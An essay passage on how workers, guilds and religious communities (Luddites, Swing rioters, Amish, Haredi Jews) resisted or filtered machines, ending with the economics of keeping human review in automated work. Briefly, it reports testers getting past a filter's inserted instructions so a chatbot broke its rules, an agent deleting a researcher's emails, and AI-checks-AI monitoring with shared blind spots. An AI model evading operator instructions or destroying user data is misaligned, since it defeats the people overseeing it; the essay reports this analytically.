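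In the model, Chinese guilds keep blocking machines into the twentieth century. In 1893 a Chinese town had to reach 53 km to find as many outside customers as it had residents, farther than an English town did in 1700. The average town had about 31,000 people and would have needed about 38,000 for the blocking to end. Chinese guilds did resist machines in this period. When investors planned a steam-powered cotton mill in Shanghai in the 1870s, the cotton cloth guild resolved that nobody should buy machine-made cloth, and officials who feared riots withheld their support. However, the guilds form before 1700 in the model, while most actually formed after 1850. Desmet and colleagues explain this difference by saying that the machines had to arrive from the West before anyone could resist them.

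In an earlier version of the theory, which Desmet and Parente described in a column for the economics website VoxEU, guilds disappear once markets grow large enough. In records from 55 Italian cities, guilds were indeed least common in the small and the large ones. In the newer model, size alone doesn't end guilds, so the Italian pattern supports it only if the large cities also competed more with their neighbours.

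The model's biggest omission is force, because it treats everything that ended resistance as compensation, including poor relief, hired guards and soldiers. Soldiers can stop a riot as effectively as a pension can, but they leave the workers poorer. The model also assumes that craftsmen who lose their trade find unskilled work at once, and that guilds in different towns can't act together or persuade a government to block imports, as the ribbon weavers did. It gives guilds no role in training or quality, so it can't be used to test Epstein's case for them.

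### The gig mill

A gig mill raised the nap, the fuzzy surface of woollen cloth, so that workers could shear it smooth. The shearmen who finished cloth in the west of England were among the best-paid workers in the industry, and they expected to lose work to the gig mill. A law from the reign of Edward VI, who died in 1553, seemed to forbid the machine.

Shearmen in Wiltshire and Somerset kept the gig mill from spreading for nearly two decades with lawsuits, strikes and violence. *The machine breakers* (Hobsbawm, 1952) reports that during three months of 1802 the Wiltshire shearmen burned hayricks and barns belonging to unpopular employers, cut down their trees, destroyed their cloth and attacked their mills. The authorities never found the people responsible, and many small masters sympathised with them.

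In Gloucestershire, shearmen already used gig mills for one type of cloth and were less willing to turn violent. Mill owners there began using the machines on another type in 1794. Desmet and colleagues, drawing on the historian Adrian Randall, report that the Gloucestershire mills could then charge less and took business from Wiltshire and Somerset, where shearmen eventually gave up their resistance.

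The shearmen could see the threat, had the power to stop it and were willing to use it. But they could not make customers pay more for Wiltshire cloth, and they lost their legal protection when Parliament repealed the old woollen laws in 1809. By 1816 petitioners recalled that "in time of War there was no giggs nor Frames at Trowbridge", a Wiltshire cloth town, and complained that the machines were spreading every day.

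The twenty-year delay still helped some workers. A shearman who was 45 in 1794 could have finished his working life without the machine, while a boy who began his apprenticeship that year would have faced it in his thirties. In *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution*, Horn (2005) counts this delay as one of the few clear successes of English machine-breakers, but adds that the region was fast losing ground to Yorkshire, and the whole woollen industry to cotton.

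### What the Luddites wanted

On 11 March 1811, workers in the village of Arnold, near Nottingham, smashed the knitting frames in a workshop. Over the next six years, people who claimed to follow an imaginary leader called Ned Ludd attacked machines across the English Midlands and North. Binfield (2004), who edited a collection of their writings, describes three groups with different complaints.

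In the Midlands, the Luddites were knitters who made stockings at home or in small workshops. They accepted knitting frames, which they had worked with for generations, but objected to employers who used wide frames to make large pieces of cheap fabric, which were then cut up and sewn into stockings that fell apart more easily. They also wanted employers to stop hiring people who had not served an apprenticeship, and to restore earlier pay rates and frame rents. They often spared the frames of employers who kept to the old terms.

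Most Yorkshire Luddites were croppers, who trimmed woollen cloth with hand shears weighing 40 or 50 pounds. They attacked gig mills and shearing frames, which threatened to replace them. In Lancashire and nearby, crowds attacked factories with steam-powered looms, often during riots over the price of food.

Hobsbawm called the Midlands attacks on machines "collective bargaining by riot". A strike was hard to organise when workers were scattered among dozens of villages and had no savings to live on. Breaking the frames guaranteed that nobody else could do the work in the meantime. In 1814 the town clerk of Nottingham explained that one firm was vulnerable to an ordinary strike because its knitters owned their frames. Most firms owned the frames and rented them out, so destroying the frames was probably the best way to put pressure on those firms.

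This method had worked before. Hobsbawm describes how miners rioting in the Northumberland coalfield in the 1740s burned pit machinery and won a large pay rise. After riots in 1726 and 1727, weavers in the west of England won an agreement with their employers that Parliament approved. The threat alone could work. In 1829 a colliery manager told the House of Lords that he didn't think mine owners in the north-east could cut wages without risking their machinery.

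The Luddites gained much less. In the Midlands they destroyed about 1,000 frames out of 25,000. Horn reports that Nottingham knitters won higher wages and an end to the cut-up stockings, and that the Yorkshire croppers kept out shearing frames in 1812, but none of these gains lasted long.

The government's response was out of proportion to the damage. In February 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. The army sent 12,000 soldiers against the Luddites, more than Wellington had taken to fight Napoleon's forces in Portugal four years earlier. The courts hanged more than thirty Luddites in 1812 and 1813. The Luddites deliberately killed very few people. The best known was William Horsfall, a Yorkshire mill owner.

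The attacks died down partly because of force, but Binfield also credits cheaper food, some concessions by employers, and the end of the Orders in Council, government orders that had cut off much of Britain's foreign trade. Desmet and colleagues see this as support for their theory, since the attacks began when trade was weak and stopped when it recovered. However, the timing fits only loosely, because the orders dated from 1807 and ended in 1812, while attacks on frames returned in 1814 and 1816.

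The frames were only part of the knitters' trouble. Wages bought less because harvests had failed, and work was scarce because of the war. Breaking a frame could press one employer to pay more, but it could not reopen a foreign market. The croppers understood their threat better, since the shearing frame was about to replace them.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Farm labourers did better than the Luddites. Threshing by hand, which separates grain from the stalks and husks, had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine let each worker thresh about five times as much. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to destroy the machines, and unrest spread across 45 counties in the name of a fictitious "Captain Swing". More than 3,000 incidents followed over the next two years, including arson and attacks on officials.

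*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) tested whether the machines caused the unrest, using newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to identify which of 9,674 parishes had them. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without one.

Parishes with machines might have differed in other ways, so Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes by soil type. Wheat was the only grain that early machines could thresh at a profit, and farmers grew less of it on heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil therefore had more machines for a reason unrelated to how discontented their labourers were. They also had more riots in 1830, though soil had made no clear difference to unrest in earlier decades, which is good evidence that the machines were a cause of the riots.

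By this method, each recorded machine led to more than six extra riots. The true effect of a single machine was probably far smaller, because the records miss most machines. Of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines, only 36 had appeared in advertisements that mentioned a threshing machine.

The link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong in parishes close to manufacturing towns, where labourers could find other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to keep animals. These comparisons are weaker evidence because they don't use the soil method, but they suggest that people fight a machine hardest when they have no other way to earn a living.

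The courts passed 252 death sentences but carried out only a small share, and they sent hundreds of people to prison or to Australia. The labourers soon lost their wage rises. But threshing machines did not return to most of southern England in similar numbers for at least a generation.

Farmers' own doubts about the machines may explain much of this success. Hobsbawm reports that some farmers put their machines out in the open for the rioters to destroy, and that many magistrates advised farmers to stop using them. The home secretary had to remind the magistrates that the law protected machines like any other property. Local taxes supported labourers who had no winter work, so a farmer who saved on wages might pay some of the saving back in tax. Caprettini and Voth mention an Oxfordshire farmer who had so many labourers to employ that he had them dig his fields with spades instead of using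 a plough.

Farmers were also harder to undercut than clothiers. A cloth buyer could switch to a mill in the next county, but a Wiltshire farmer had to thresh his wheat near the farm. Threshing was a small part of the price of bread, and tariffs kept out much foreign grain. A farmer who went back to hand threshing could therefore stay in business.

### Why machine-breaking went further in France

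French workers broke fewer machines than English workers for most of the eighteenth century, but they broke many during the revolution in 1789. Around Rouen, in Normandy, crowds destroyed more than 700 spinning machines between July and October. In Troyes, a crowd murdered the mayor in September, partly because he had favoured machines. The next day the city's leaders banned mechanised spinning.

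Horn argues that the fear lasted longer than the riots. English manufacturers could expect the state to defend them. When a mob destroyed James Hargreaves's first spinning jenny in 1767 and a crowd took apart others two years later, he moved to Nottinghamshire, a county known for attacks on machinery, to start again. French manufacturers could not expect the same protection, and textile firms in Troyes quietly dropped plans to buy English machines. They turned instead to linen and fine cotton, which employed more people by hand, and told the national government that rioters often attacked machines. Investment in machinery there did not resume until about 1800.

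In September 1789, a crowd in Saint-Étienne burned the workshop where Jacques Sauvade made forks and other metal goods by machine. The authorities sent troops too late to stop the fire. Sauvade moved his fork-making to Mirecourt, in eastern France, where metalworkers accepted the machines. The industry flourished there and died out in Saint-Étienne, where the fork-makers had opposed the machines.

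By 1815 French industry was about a generation behind English industry, and Horn blames machine-breaking for part of the gap. Other historians disagree. Charles Ballot concluded that workers' hostility had not been a serious obstacle to machines in France. War, smuggling and shortages of raw materials also held French manufacturers back, especially after 1800. The Troyes firms' explanation is good evidence for that city, but it can't show how much of the national delay came from fear.

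France also fits poorly with the theory that competition ends resistance. After a 1786 trade treaty let in more English goods, the cloth town of Abbeville faced severe competition, and its previously peaceful workers began to break machines. In the model, competition helps because firms that adopt machines win enough customers to compensate their workers, but firms already losing customers to England had little to share.

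### Which refusals lasted, and who paid

Most of these workers could recognise a dangerous machine, stop it for a while and find people willing to risk prison or death to do so. They differed in whether they could bear the cost of refusing it while others automated, and in whether their rule survived pressure.

| Case | Could the group bear the cost? | Did the rule survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Ribbon loom | Yes, where the state kept out cheap ribbons | For generations in some places, but not in Leiden |
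| Gig mill in Wiltshire and Somerset | No, because mills elsewhere were cheaper | About two decades |
| Midlands Luddites | Only briefly, while trade was poor | No, the state used force and the concessions lapsed |
| Threshing machines in southern England | Yes, because the saving was small and farms could not move | At least a generation |
| Fork-making in Saint-Étienne | No, the business moved to Mirecourt | The machines stayed away, but so did the work |

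Hobsbawm observes that employers usually brought in machines during good years, when workers could find other jobs and had less reason to fight. By the time trade declined, new workers were already running the machines, and the old craftsmen could damage the equipment but no longer had bargaining power.

When a trade succeeded in refusing machines, customers usually paid higher prices. They may have received better cloth in return, since Binfield notes that shearing frames could not match the quality of hand-cropped cloth. But customers who preferred the better cloth could have kept buying it after the machines arrived, and a ban took away the choice of cheaper cloth.

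Refusing machines often hurt people outside the trade more than it hurt customers. Many of the new machines needed less training, so keeping them out also shut out women, as well as men who had never been able to afford an apprenticeship. Women did not always gain from machines, though, because hand spinning was one of the few trades open to them. In 1789 the city of Troyes banned mechanised spinning to calm the hand spinners, although its leaders knew that the ban would put at least 800 other people out of work. Two years later, hundreds of women there stopped manufacturers from introducing spinning jennies.

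## Religious communities that choose which machines to admit

The Old Order Amish, a Christian group in North America who dress plainly and travel by horse and buggy, restrict only their own use of machines, whereas a guild also had to keep a machine out of its competitors' workshops. They accept that their neighbours drive cars and watch television, and hardly anyone tries to make the Amish do the same. They want to protect their families and congregations more than any trade, and they have kept up their restrictions for over a century while almost everybody around them automated.

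### How an Amish district decides

Each Amish church district, a congregation of 20 to 40 households, has its own Ordnung, the largely unwritten rules that cover clothing, transport, technology and much else. No central authority makes rules for all the Amish. Members usually reaffirm their district's Ordnung twice a year, before communion, and people who join the church as young adults promise at baptism to follow it.

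An Amish church's decision about a new device often begins with some members using it. *Amish Workarounds* (Ems, 2014), a study of business owners in northern Indiana, describes a period of improvisation, after which the church settles on a rule that then spreads. Meanwhile, ministers talk to members in private and in public to find out how they feel and to influence them. In *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, Ems reports that the Amish care little about how a device works and a great deal about how it would affect the people around it.

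A community's decision about a machine can change. *Sinful Network or Divine Service* (Umble, 2003) reports that promoters founded 14 telephone companies in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, between 1898 and 1912. Amish leaders there banned telephones from homes around 1910 but later accepted shared ones in sheds outside. Over the century, members came to see the telephone as necessary for business and for reaching doctors and relatives.

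If somebody breaks a rule, a minister or deacon normally visits first and asks them to stop. The church may then expect a confession in front of the congregation. It can excommunicate a baptised member who still refuses, and other members will shun that person, for example by not eating at the same table.

Disagreements can also split a community. In the 1980s, most members in one part of northern Indiana wanted kerosene refrigerators, but some of their leaders did not. Many churches accepted the refrigerators, one conservative bishop lost his position, and a small group moved to southern Michigan to live without them. Such splits help explain why the rules vary so much. Michigan Public's *Amish Community Not Anti-Technology, Just More Thoughtful* (2013) describes a Lancaster family whose buggy has battery-powered windscreen wipers, while stricter districts refuse far simpler comforts.

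### Keeping the benefit and removing the harm

Many Amish devices are ordinary machines with something removed. Ems describes three of the four examples in the table. The fourth, compressed air, is common in Amish workshops.

| Device | What it lets people do | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box phone | Call customers and home from a building site | Texting, the internet, private calls |
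| Plain computer | Write documents, keep accounts, print invoices | Internet, sound, photographs, games |
| Email by fax | Receive orders from customers who work online | A web browser |
| Tools run on compressed air | Saw, sand and drill at nearly modern speed | Electric sockets and a link to the grid |

The black-box phone came from a settlement where about 100 construction crews left for work each day. Many members already had mobile phones, and several ministers wanted them to give these up. The ministers feared that private texts would make affairs easier and that smartphones would bring pornography. The black-box phone, which was the replacement, is a landline telephone wired to a box that connects it to the mobile network. It runs off a vehicle's cigarette lighter, and some crews carry it in a plywood case. It is deliberately awkward to carry, the whole crew shares it, and everyone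 nearby can hear the call.

In a compressed-air workshop, a diesel engine drives a compressor, and pipes carry the air to tools fitted with air motors. The owner gets most of the power of an electric workshop, but the system can't power a television. Other districts allow generators. A bishop whom Ems calls Leon ran the lights and tools in his furniture workshop from a large diesel generator, and kept a small one at home for the washing machine and wells.

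When no modified device exists, the Amish often pay an outsider to use the ordinary one. The business owners Ems interviewed hired cars with drivers and had non-Amish people build their websites, file their taxes and do their online banking. One of them, Amos, said relying on outsiders made it harder for him to use technology in ways he shouldn't. The inconvenience is intentional, like a rule that slows an office down so people have time to object.

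### Phones the church forbids

Ems repeatedly met people who owned mobile phones despite their church's rule against them. Noah, a 57-year-old minister and businessman, had a smartphone and a Facebook account. He told Ems that how people use a technology matters more than whether they use it. He tried to set a good example, asked others to hold him accountable and admitted his mistakes.

Ems doesn't regard this as hypocrisy and describes the formal rule as one of several controls, along with teaching young people the reasons for it, following older arrangements and treating proper use as a mark of being Amish. Some members also keep contested devices out of sight, which Amish America's *Amish On Using High Tech* describes as not rubbing it in people's faces. Even if people break the rule discreetly, it may still stop them from texting at dinner.

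But the same behaviour could also mean that the rule is starting to collapse. Visiting one couple, Ems found a phone charger on the bedroom floor, about five feet from their baby's crib. Amish churches had put telephones in sheds to keep them out of family life. Ems's informants were also mostly leaders, who have reasons to say the system works. All five men in the 2014 study held church office and owned businesses, in a settlement more open to technology than most. Telling flexibility from collapse would require revisiting the same families years later, as the historian Steven Nolt recommended in a review of Ems's book, *Virtually Amish* (2023).

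### Why the arrangement has lasted

The Amish are thriving, at least in numbers. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that 421,200 Amish live in 3,285 districts in North America, and that their population has grown 32% since 2017. At least 85% of their children join the church as adults.

Births explain most of the Amish population's growth. Cory Anderson, a population researcher at Penn State, found that the average Amish woman has 6.1 children and that only 154 outsiders had joined in 70 or 80 years. If 85% of the children stay, each couple is replaced by about 5.2 Amish adults. Ignoring early deaths, the population would hold steady even if only a third stayed, so its growth is weak evidence that members like the rules. The retention rate is better evidence, but it also depends on how hard it is to leave.

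*Small businesses* let the Amish earn a living without matching the technology of large firms. Because Amish families are large, there is too little farmland for all the young people who want it (Peaceful Societies, *Amish Adopt, but Question, Modern Technology*, 2017), so many have gone into furniture, construction and retail. A repairman in Ems's study got all his work on motor homes through local dealers and didn't need a mobile phone. Amish firms also have an advantage with some products. Tourists and furniture buyers may value a product because Amish people made it, and large manufacturers have little interest in horse-drawn ploughs. The guild weaver had no such advantage, because his customers could buy much the same ribbon made by machine.

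Going without technology can cost a business money. Amos and his five Amish partners lost $200,000 because they had no proper stock records and had been charging too little in their shop. They brought in an offline computerised till and stock system. They were then considering a non-Amish majority owner who could use more technology, which would keep the partners within their church's rules but give an outsider control of the business.

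Amish people usually share the cost of bad luck through mutual aid instead of commercial insurance. When a building that housed one of Amos's businesses burned down, church members put up a new one within days. A family that leaves the community therefore loses this protection as well as its friends.

*The difficulty of leaving* holds the group together in a less attractive way. Ems mentions that Amish children get relatively little formal education, medicine is limited, the community strictly enforces gender roles, and shunning can be devastating. Amish schooling normally ends after eighth grade, at about 14, so someone who leaves at 20 competes for jobs against people with several more years of school. Anderson found that those who leave tend to stay close to Amish areas. Some still keep parts of the life they grew up with. *She left Amish life. Now millions watch her cook in Amish dress*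 (Murphy, 2026) profiles Lovina Zook, who shows a large online audience how she cooks, using technology her community once forbade her.

These consequences of leaving make the 85% hard to interpret. Some people stay because they value a life in which their neighbours would rebuild their house, and others because they would lose their parents if they left. Even so, an arrangement that most children accept as adults has lasted better than any of the machine bans that craftsmen won by force.

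### What the Amish depend on

Amish communities can refuse cars partly because outsiders drive their crews to building sites and truck their furniture away. They also use ordinary hospitals, whose doctors had far more schooling than any Amish child gets. Anderson puts Amish life expectancy at 81.2 years, a few years above the American average. Healthy rural living may explain some of this, but such a life expectancy would be hard to reach without modern medicine nearby.

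These communities also need legal exemptions. In 1965, Congress exempted self-employed Amish people from Social Security, on condition that their church looked after its own dependants. That exemption covers only religious groups that have existed since 1950, so a new community that copied the Amish could not get it. In 1972, in *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after eighth grade.

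A religious community's freedom to refuse a machine can shrink without anyone repealing a law. CBN News' *Amish Man Reportedly Jailed Over Electronic Permit* (2026) covers a dispute in Minnesota, where Amish people accuse a county of unfair policies. If a county office accepts only electronic applications, someone whose church forbids using a computer has to find a go-between or break either the church's rules or the county's.

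The Amish refuse to fight in wars, and the United States has let them do other service instead, but American forces still defend them. A country that gave up a militarily useful machine would have no such protection unless it had a dependable ally, so the Amish record is little evidence of whether a state could do the same.

The Amish contribute to the wider society by paying income and property taxes and selling goods that their neighbours want. Their example shows that a minority can keep humans in many steps of its work while living inside an automated society, but not whether a whole society could do the same.

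### Calling a chatbot from a flip phone

Lewis Wengerd, a 21-year-old Amish man in Holmes County, Ohio, works for a concrete contractor who asked him to research an excavating machine. He had no computer at hand, and his church bans smartphones, so he used his flip phone to call 1-800-CHATGPT, which connects callers to a voice version of the chatbot.

His story comes from Erik German's *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026), a New York Magazine article about Amish people in the county who have taken up AI. Lewis's relative Daniel Wengerd is a minister who took part in his congregation's decisions to ban smartphones and social media but allow flip phones, e-bikes, solar power and filtered internet access. He used ChatGPT to help write his wife a Valentine, and she noticed because it was too eloquent.

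Most uses are more practical, such as writing emails, checking contracts and tracking production. Ian Wengerd, whose metal-fabrication firm employs about 30 people, said that if he had only a fax machine and voicemail, "I'd have to shut my doors". Harrison Dupré points out in *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT* that the people in the article keep AI almost entirely at work. John Wengerd, 19, said he can't lie in bed asking a chatbot questions, so it isn't within reach when he is vulnerable.

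The magazine article's title suggests more enthusiasm for AI than the estimates support. Marcus Yoder, of a local Amish and Mennonite heritage centre, estimates that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County have internet access, and that fewer than 10% of those have tried generative AI. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* puts this at fewer than 2,000 people in a settlement of around 40,000. Many of the examples also come from one extended family of early adopters. They show that AI can fit within the rules of a fairly liberal district, but not that the Amish in general want it.

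Lewis's phone call matters, even if few others make one, because it shows that his church's smartphone ban no longer keeps out a machine that will talk to anyone about anything at any hour. The church allowed flip phones, and that worked while they could reach only other people. The ban still keeps out pictures, videos and endless scrolling.

The Amish process works best when a device stays as it was when the church examined it. A district could watch the black-box phone in use for a year and know what it was accepting, because nobody could add texting to it overnight. A company can change a chatbot after the church has examined it. Ems foresaw part of this problem in 2014, suggesting that the process might need revision as devices gained more functions, with more weight on teaching self-restraint.

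A rule about where people use a machine may hold up better than a rule about which machines they can use. John's restraint depends on keeping the computer at work, whatever its software can do. He is less protected with a phone in his pocket, because he could call the chatbot from bed.

### The dispute over machine-made matzah

Jewish authorities argued over a similar question about a much simpler machine, one that rolls dough for matzah, the flat, unleavened bread that Jews eat at Passover. By tradition, bakers must mix, roll and bake the dough within 18 minutes, before it can start to rise. Isaac Singer, a French Jew, invented a rolling machine in 1838, and similar machines spread east across Europe.

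In 1859 Solomon Kluger, a rabbi in Brody (now in Ukraine), published a ruling, supported by other rabbis, against the machines. Joseph Saul Nathanson, the rabbi of nearby Lemberg (now Lviv), defended the machines in a reply. The two men disagreed about three things.

Under Jewish law, whoever makes matzah for the first night of Passover must intend it for the commandment to eat matzah that night. The law doesn't accept the work of someone who can't form that intention, such as a small child, and Kluger argued that a machine can't form it either. Defenders of the machine answered that its operator supplies the intention, as a baker does when using a rolling pin.

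*Supervision.* Opponents of machine-made matzah feared that scraps of dough would stick in the machinery, rise, and spoil later batches. Defenders thought the machine was safer because it worked faster than tired or careless people and left less to supervise. Some early machines also cut the matzah into rounds, and the trimmings went back into the dough. Manufacturers could avoid this by making the matzah square.

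Kluger objected that matzah machines would take income from poor people, who paid for their own Passover expenses by rolling matzah. Nathanson replied that by this reasoning the rabbis should have banned printing to protect scribes. Jewish scholars had welcomed the printing press. An essay in the journal Sapir (2023) quotes David Ganz, a rabbi born in 1541, who wrote that without printing "Torah would have been forgotten from Israel".

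Engineers can weaken the objection about scraps by making a machine that is easier to clean. The livelihood argument would lose its force if the community gave the poor the same money. But a faster or cleaner machine would not satisfy someone who thinks that a person has to do the work for it to count.

Neither side fully won the dispute over machine-made matzah. Many Hasidic Jews still eat only handmade matzah at Passover, others eat it at the ritual meal and machine-made matzah for the rest of the week, and others eat machine-made matzah throughout. Handmade matzah costs several times as much, and the people who want it pay the difference. The disagreement could last peacefully because buyers can tell which kind they are getting and each community can supervise its own bakery.

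### Filtered phones and rulings on AI

Haredi Jews, who follow a strict interpretation of Jewish law, now have the harder task of regulating a technology that people can use alone. In January 2000, 29 Haredi rabbis issued a ban on the internet. In 2012, about 40,000 men filled a New York baseball stadium to hear rabbis warn against it. The anthropologist Ayala Fader told Keene, in *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?*, that leaders originally wanted a total ban but soon saw that this was impossible. They settled for filters and for "kosher" phones, which have a restricted internet connection or none. Online trade has since become vital to Haredi communities, partly because it lets women work from home.

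Chatbots that answer calls and texts bypassed this compromise. On 4 January 2026, senior rabbis met in Lakewood, New Jersey, to discuss AI services that people could reach from a kosher phone. They called for a day of fasting and for technical measures such as blocking AI texting. Israel National News reports that a committee of rabbis in Israel can have telephone numbers blocked on kosher phones, but that the United States has no equivalent. The Israeli committee still has to find each number before it can have it blocked.

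Besides objecting to forbidden content, the Lakewood rabbis worried that people who get used to an agreeable chatbot will cope badly with a husband or wife who disagrees. They also argued that studying the Torah requires *ameilut*, or toil. One leader told Keene that he wants people to open the book and come up with a question and an answer themselves, because "it's not just end result. It's the process." Like Kluger's point about intention, this argument doesn't weaken as machines become more accurate, and it may even get stronger because the shortcut becomes more tempting.

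Some rulings restrict a kind of activity instead of a device. Israel National News' *Gur Hasidim prohibit use of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a letter in which rabbis of the Ger (or Gur) Hasidic movement forbade any interaction with AI. *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend* (Spiriton, 2026) gives a less absolute account. It says the rabbis banned open conversation with a chatbot, even for earning a living, but allowed limited, filtered use, guided by an oversight centre, of tools that produce technical work without free conversation. A rule like this would cover Lewis Wengerd's phone call, which a ban on smartphones did not.

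It is difficult to enforce, however. In the Israeli city of Bnei Brak, Spiriton's outlet, Shomrim, tested a chatbot on a public computer with the strictest level of Haredi filtering. The filtering company partly relies on inserting instructions into the AI. Within minutes the testers got past these, and the chatbot discussed atheism and encouraged a supposed student to join the army, against his rabbis' advice. As with the agent that kept deleting a researcher's emails, nothing outside the AI enforced the instructions.

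Stronger filters also lead some users to remove them. David, a 32-year-old from a conservative community, told Spiriton that several of his friends had removed their strict filters because these made AI useless for work. This left them with less protection from everything else online. Binyamin Chuta, a rabbi who strongly opposes AI, said that his own daughters regularly use it in their jobs.

Chuta worries most about authority. He fears that people will ask a chatbot for religious rulings, see every opinion, and choose the easiest. Even if it never made a mistake, he said, it would be "a rabbi that gives permission for everything". But chatbots may help people who want to leave such communities. Malki, 21, left a closed Hasidic community about a year before the article appeared, after her parents tried to marry her off quickly. She had grown up believing that outsiders were monstrous and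 was too frightened to contact the groups that help people leave, so the control that kept her community together had also kept her from finding out that she could live elsewhere. A chatbot helped her think about work, relationships and what to tell her parents.

Outside institutions can make such rules easier to keep. According to The Yeshiva World's *NO SMARTPHONE NEEDED*, Clalit, Israel's largest health fund, is developing a conversational telephone service so that people with kosher phones can check symptoms and book appointments, which until now required an app or internet access. The service will also get patients used to asking a machine for advice on a device that their rabbis approved because it seemed safe.

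### Deciding about whole categories

In *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), an encyclical (a formal letter of Catholic teaching), Pope Leo XIV calls AI a valuable tool that needs "a measured and vigilant approach" and denies that it is morally neutral. He also takes up John Paul II's question of whether a technology makes human life "more human". An employer who applied that question to work would have to consider what a job does for the person who holds it as well as what it produces. And if AI isn't neutral, an official who delegates a decision to it has made a moral choice and can't treat the result as a mere calculation.

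In Front Porch Republic's *Magnifica Humanitas, Artificial Intelligence, and Amish Country*, the historian Dixie Dillon Lane doubts that people can be vigilant about every new product, because new ones appear faster than anyone can judge them. Lane suggests following the example of the Amish, who ruled out cars as a category before working out when a member might ride in one. A school could likewise decide whether AI belongs in teaching at all, and then consider exceptions.

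The Ger ruling comes close to this method, and the experience of David's community suggests the method's limits. A broad rule is harder to evade than a list of banned devices, but it also forbids more of what people need to earn a living, so more of them will break it. "You have to create rules that people will follow," Keene told Byron (2026) in *The Jewish Case Against AI*. Violations of the Amish rule against owning cars are also easier to see. A whole district would notice a car in the yard, but nobody can tell from a distance whether a man on a flip phone is talking to a person or a machine.

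## What a human step costs, and how rivals can agree to keep it

An Amish furniture maker can work more slowly than a factory because some customers pay extra for Amish furniture. Most firms and armies have no such customers, so they fall behind if they wait for a person and their rivals don't. A human step that causes a small delay today can become a serious handicap as machines get faster.

### The arithmetic of delay

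Suppose a job takes 100 hours, and people spend 10 of them on decisions and approvals. A company keeps people on those 10 hours and gives the other 90 hours of work to machines that are 100 times faster. The machines finish their part in 0.9 hours, so the whole job takes 10.9 hours, about a ninth of the original time.

In general, if people keep a share h of the original working time and machines do the rest s times faster, then

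speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Engineers call this Amdahl's law. With h = 10%, the speed-up can never exceed a factor of 10, because the people would still take 10 hours even if the machines were infinitely fast.

A rival that drops the human step finishes the same job in one hour, about 11 times as fast as the first company. If machines become 1,000 times faster than people, the first company's speed-up barely changes, from 9.2 to 9.9, but the rival finishes about 100 times as fast as the first company. The rival's advantage is 1 + h(s − 1), so it keeps growing as the machines' relative speed, s, increases, even if people never get slower.

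The human share must also include waiting time. An approval may take five minutes, but if the request arrives at 6 p.m. and the reviewer returns at 9 a.m., the work is delayed by 15 hours. Hiring reviewers for a night shift would remove most of that delay without weakening the check.

### Using less human time

Suppose the 10 human hours consist of 60 ten-minute approvals, and people spend half of each one remembering what the job is about. The company could reduce the human time in several ways.

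| Arrangement | Human time | Whole job | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all 60 actions one at a time | 10 hours | 10.9 hours | 9 |
| Approve them in six batches of 10 | 5.5 hours | 6.4 hours | 16 |
| Check a random 12 of the 60 | 2 hours | 2.9 hours | 34 |
| Approve only the 3 largest decisions, for 20 minutes each | 1 hour | 1.9 hours | 53 |

When people review work in batches, the machines must either wait for the review or carry on with work that a reviewer may later reject. Reviewing only a sample lets most errors take effect, so it suits actions that someone can undo.

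Approving only large decisions saves the most time, but the company has to know which decisions are large. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes five criteria for software security: consequence, reversibility, time-criticality, verifiability and adversarial exposure (whether an attacker could be influencing the system). Deleting a customer's database has serious consequences and is hard to reverse, so a person should approve it. Blocking an attack in progress may be too urgent to wait for approval.

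Searching software for flaws doesn't change it, so the search rarely needs approval. In a 2025 contest held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted flaws. A company could let such a system search all night and have a person decide in the morning which repairs to install.

A company might also replace the human reviewer with a second AI. Suppose one AI makes a mistake in 10% of tasks, and the AI checking its work is unable to spot mistakes in 10% of tasks. If their failures are independent, 1% of tasks end with an uncaught mistake. If both fail on the same tasks, the figure is 10%. Ghanem argues that AI systems with the same training data or underlying model are likely to share blind spots, and that buying them from different companies doesn't guarantee independence. People share blind spots too, so Ghanem wants organizations to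 measure how often each pair of maker and checker fails together.

### Why human work gets relatively more expensive

A human step can become more expensive even if it takes no longer than before. The economists William Baumol and William Bowen explained why in the 1960s, using the performing arts. A string quartet still needs four people and the same amount of time to play a piece by Beethoven, while a factory worker now produces far more per hour than in Beethoven's day. Factories can afford higher wages, so orchestras must also pay more or lose their musicians to other jobs. Concerts therefore become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

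Suppose a report takes ten hours to write and one hour to review, and both kinds of work cost $50 an hour. The review makes up 9% of the $550 total. If AI cuts the cost of writing from $500 to $5, the review still costs $50 but makes up 91% of the total, and a manager looking for savings will notice the review first.

If wages then double, the review will cost $100 and the whole report $105, which is still far less than the $550 it cost before. Baumol similarly argued that a country can afford healthcare and education even as they take up more of its spending, because other things have become cheaper. But a company can't rely on this if its competitors drop the review and sell their reports for $5.

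The cost disease raises wages only if people have better-paid alternatives. If AI took over most other jobs, many people might compete to be reviewers, and their pay could fall. Human review would still look expensive compared with machine work if the price of machine work fell faster than reviewers' pay.

### When the cost is bearable

A company can easily afford a human step when customers pay for the human part, as they do for handmade matzah. The step can also be worth paying for when errors do great harm. If one report in 100 contains an error and a $50 review of each report catches half of the errors, the company pays $50 / (0.01 × 0.5) = $10,000 for each error it stops. That would be worth paying to prevent a bridge collapse, but not a misspelled name in a newsletter.

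Sometimes speed matters little, or no rival can exploit the delay. A court that spends a week on a judgment doesn't lose cases to a faster court. New York can keep its subway conductors because no rival subway sells cheaper rides, although riders and taxpayers pay for them. A law that every competitor must follow has a similar effect, as long as customers can't easily buy from somewhere the law doesn't apply.

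In some competitions, even a small delay is enough to lose. In high-frequency trading, for example, shortening a human approval from ten seconds to one would make no difference, because a firm can lose a trade to a rival whose computers are millionths of a second faster.

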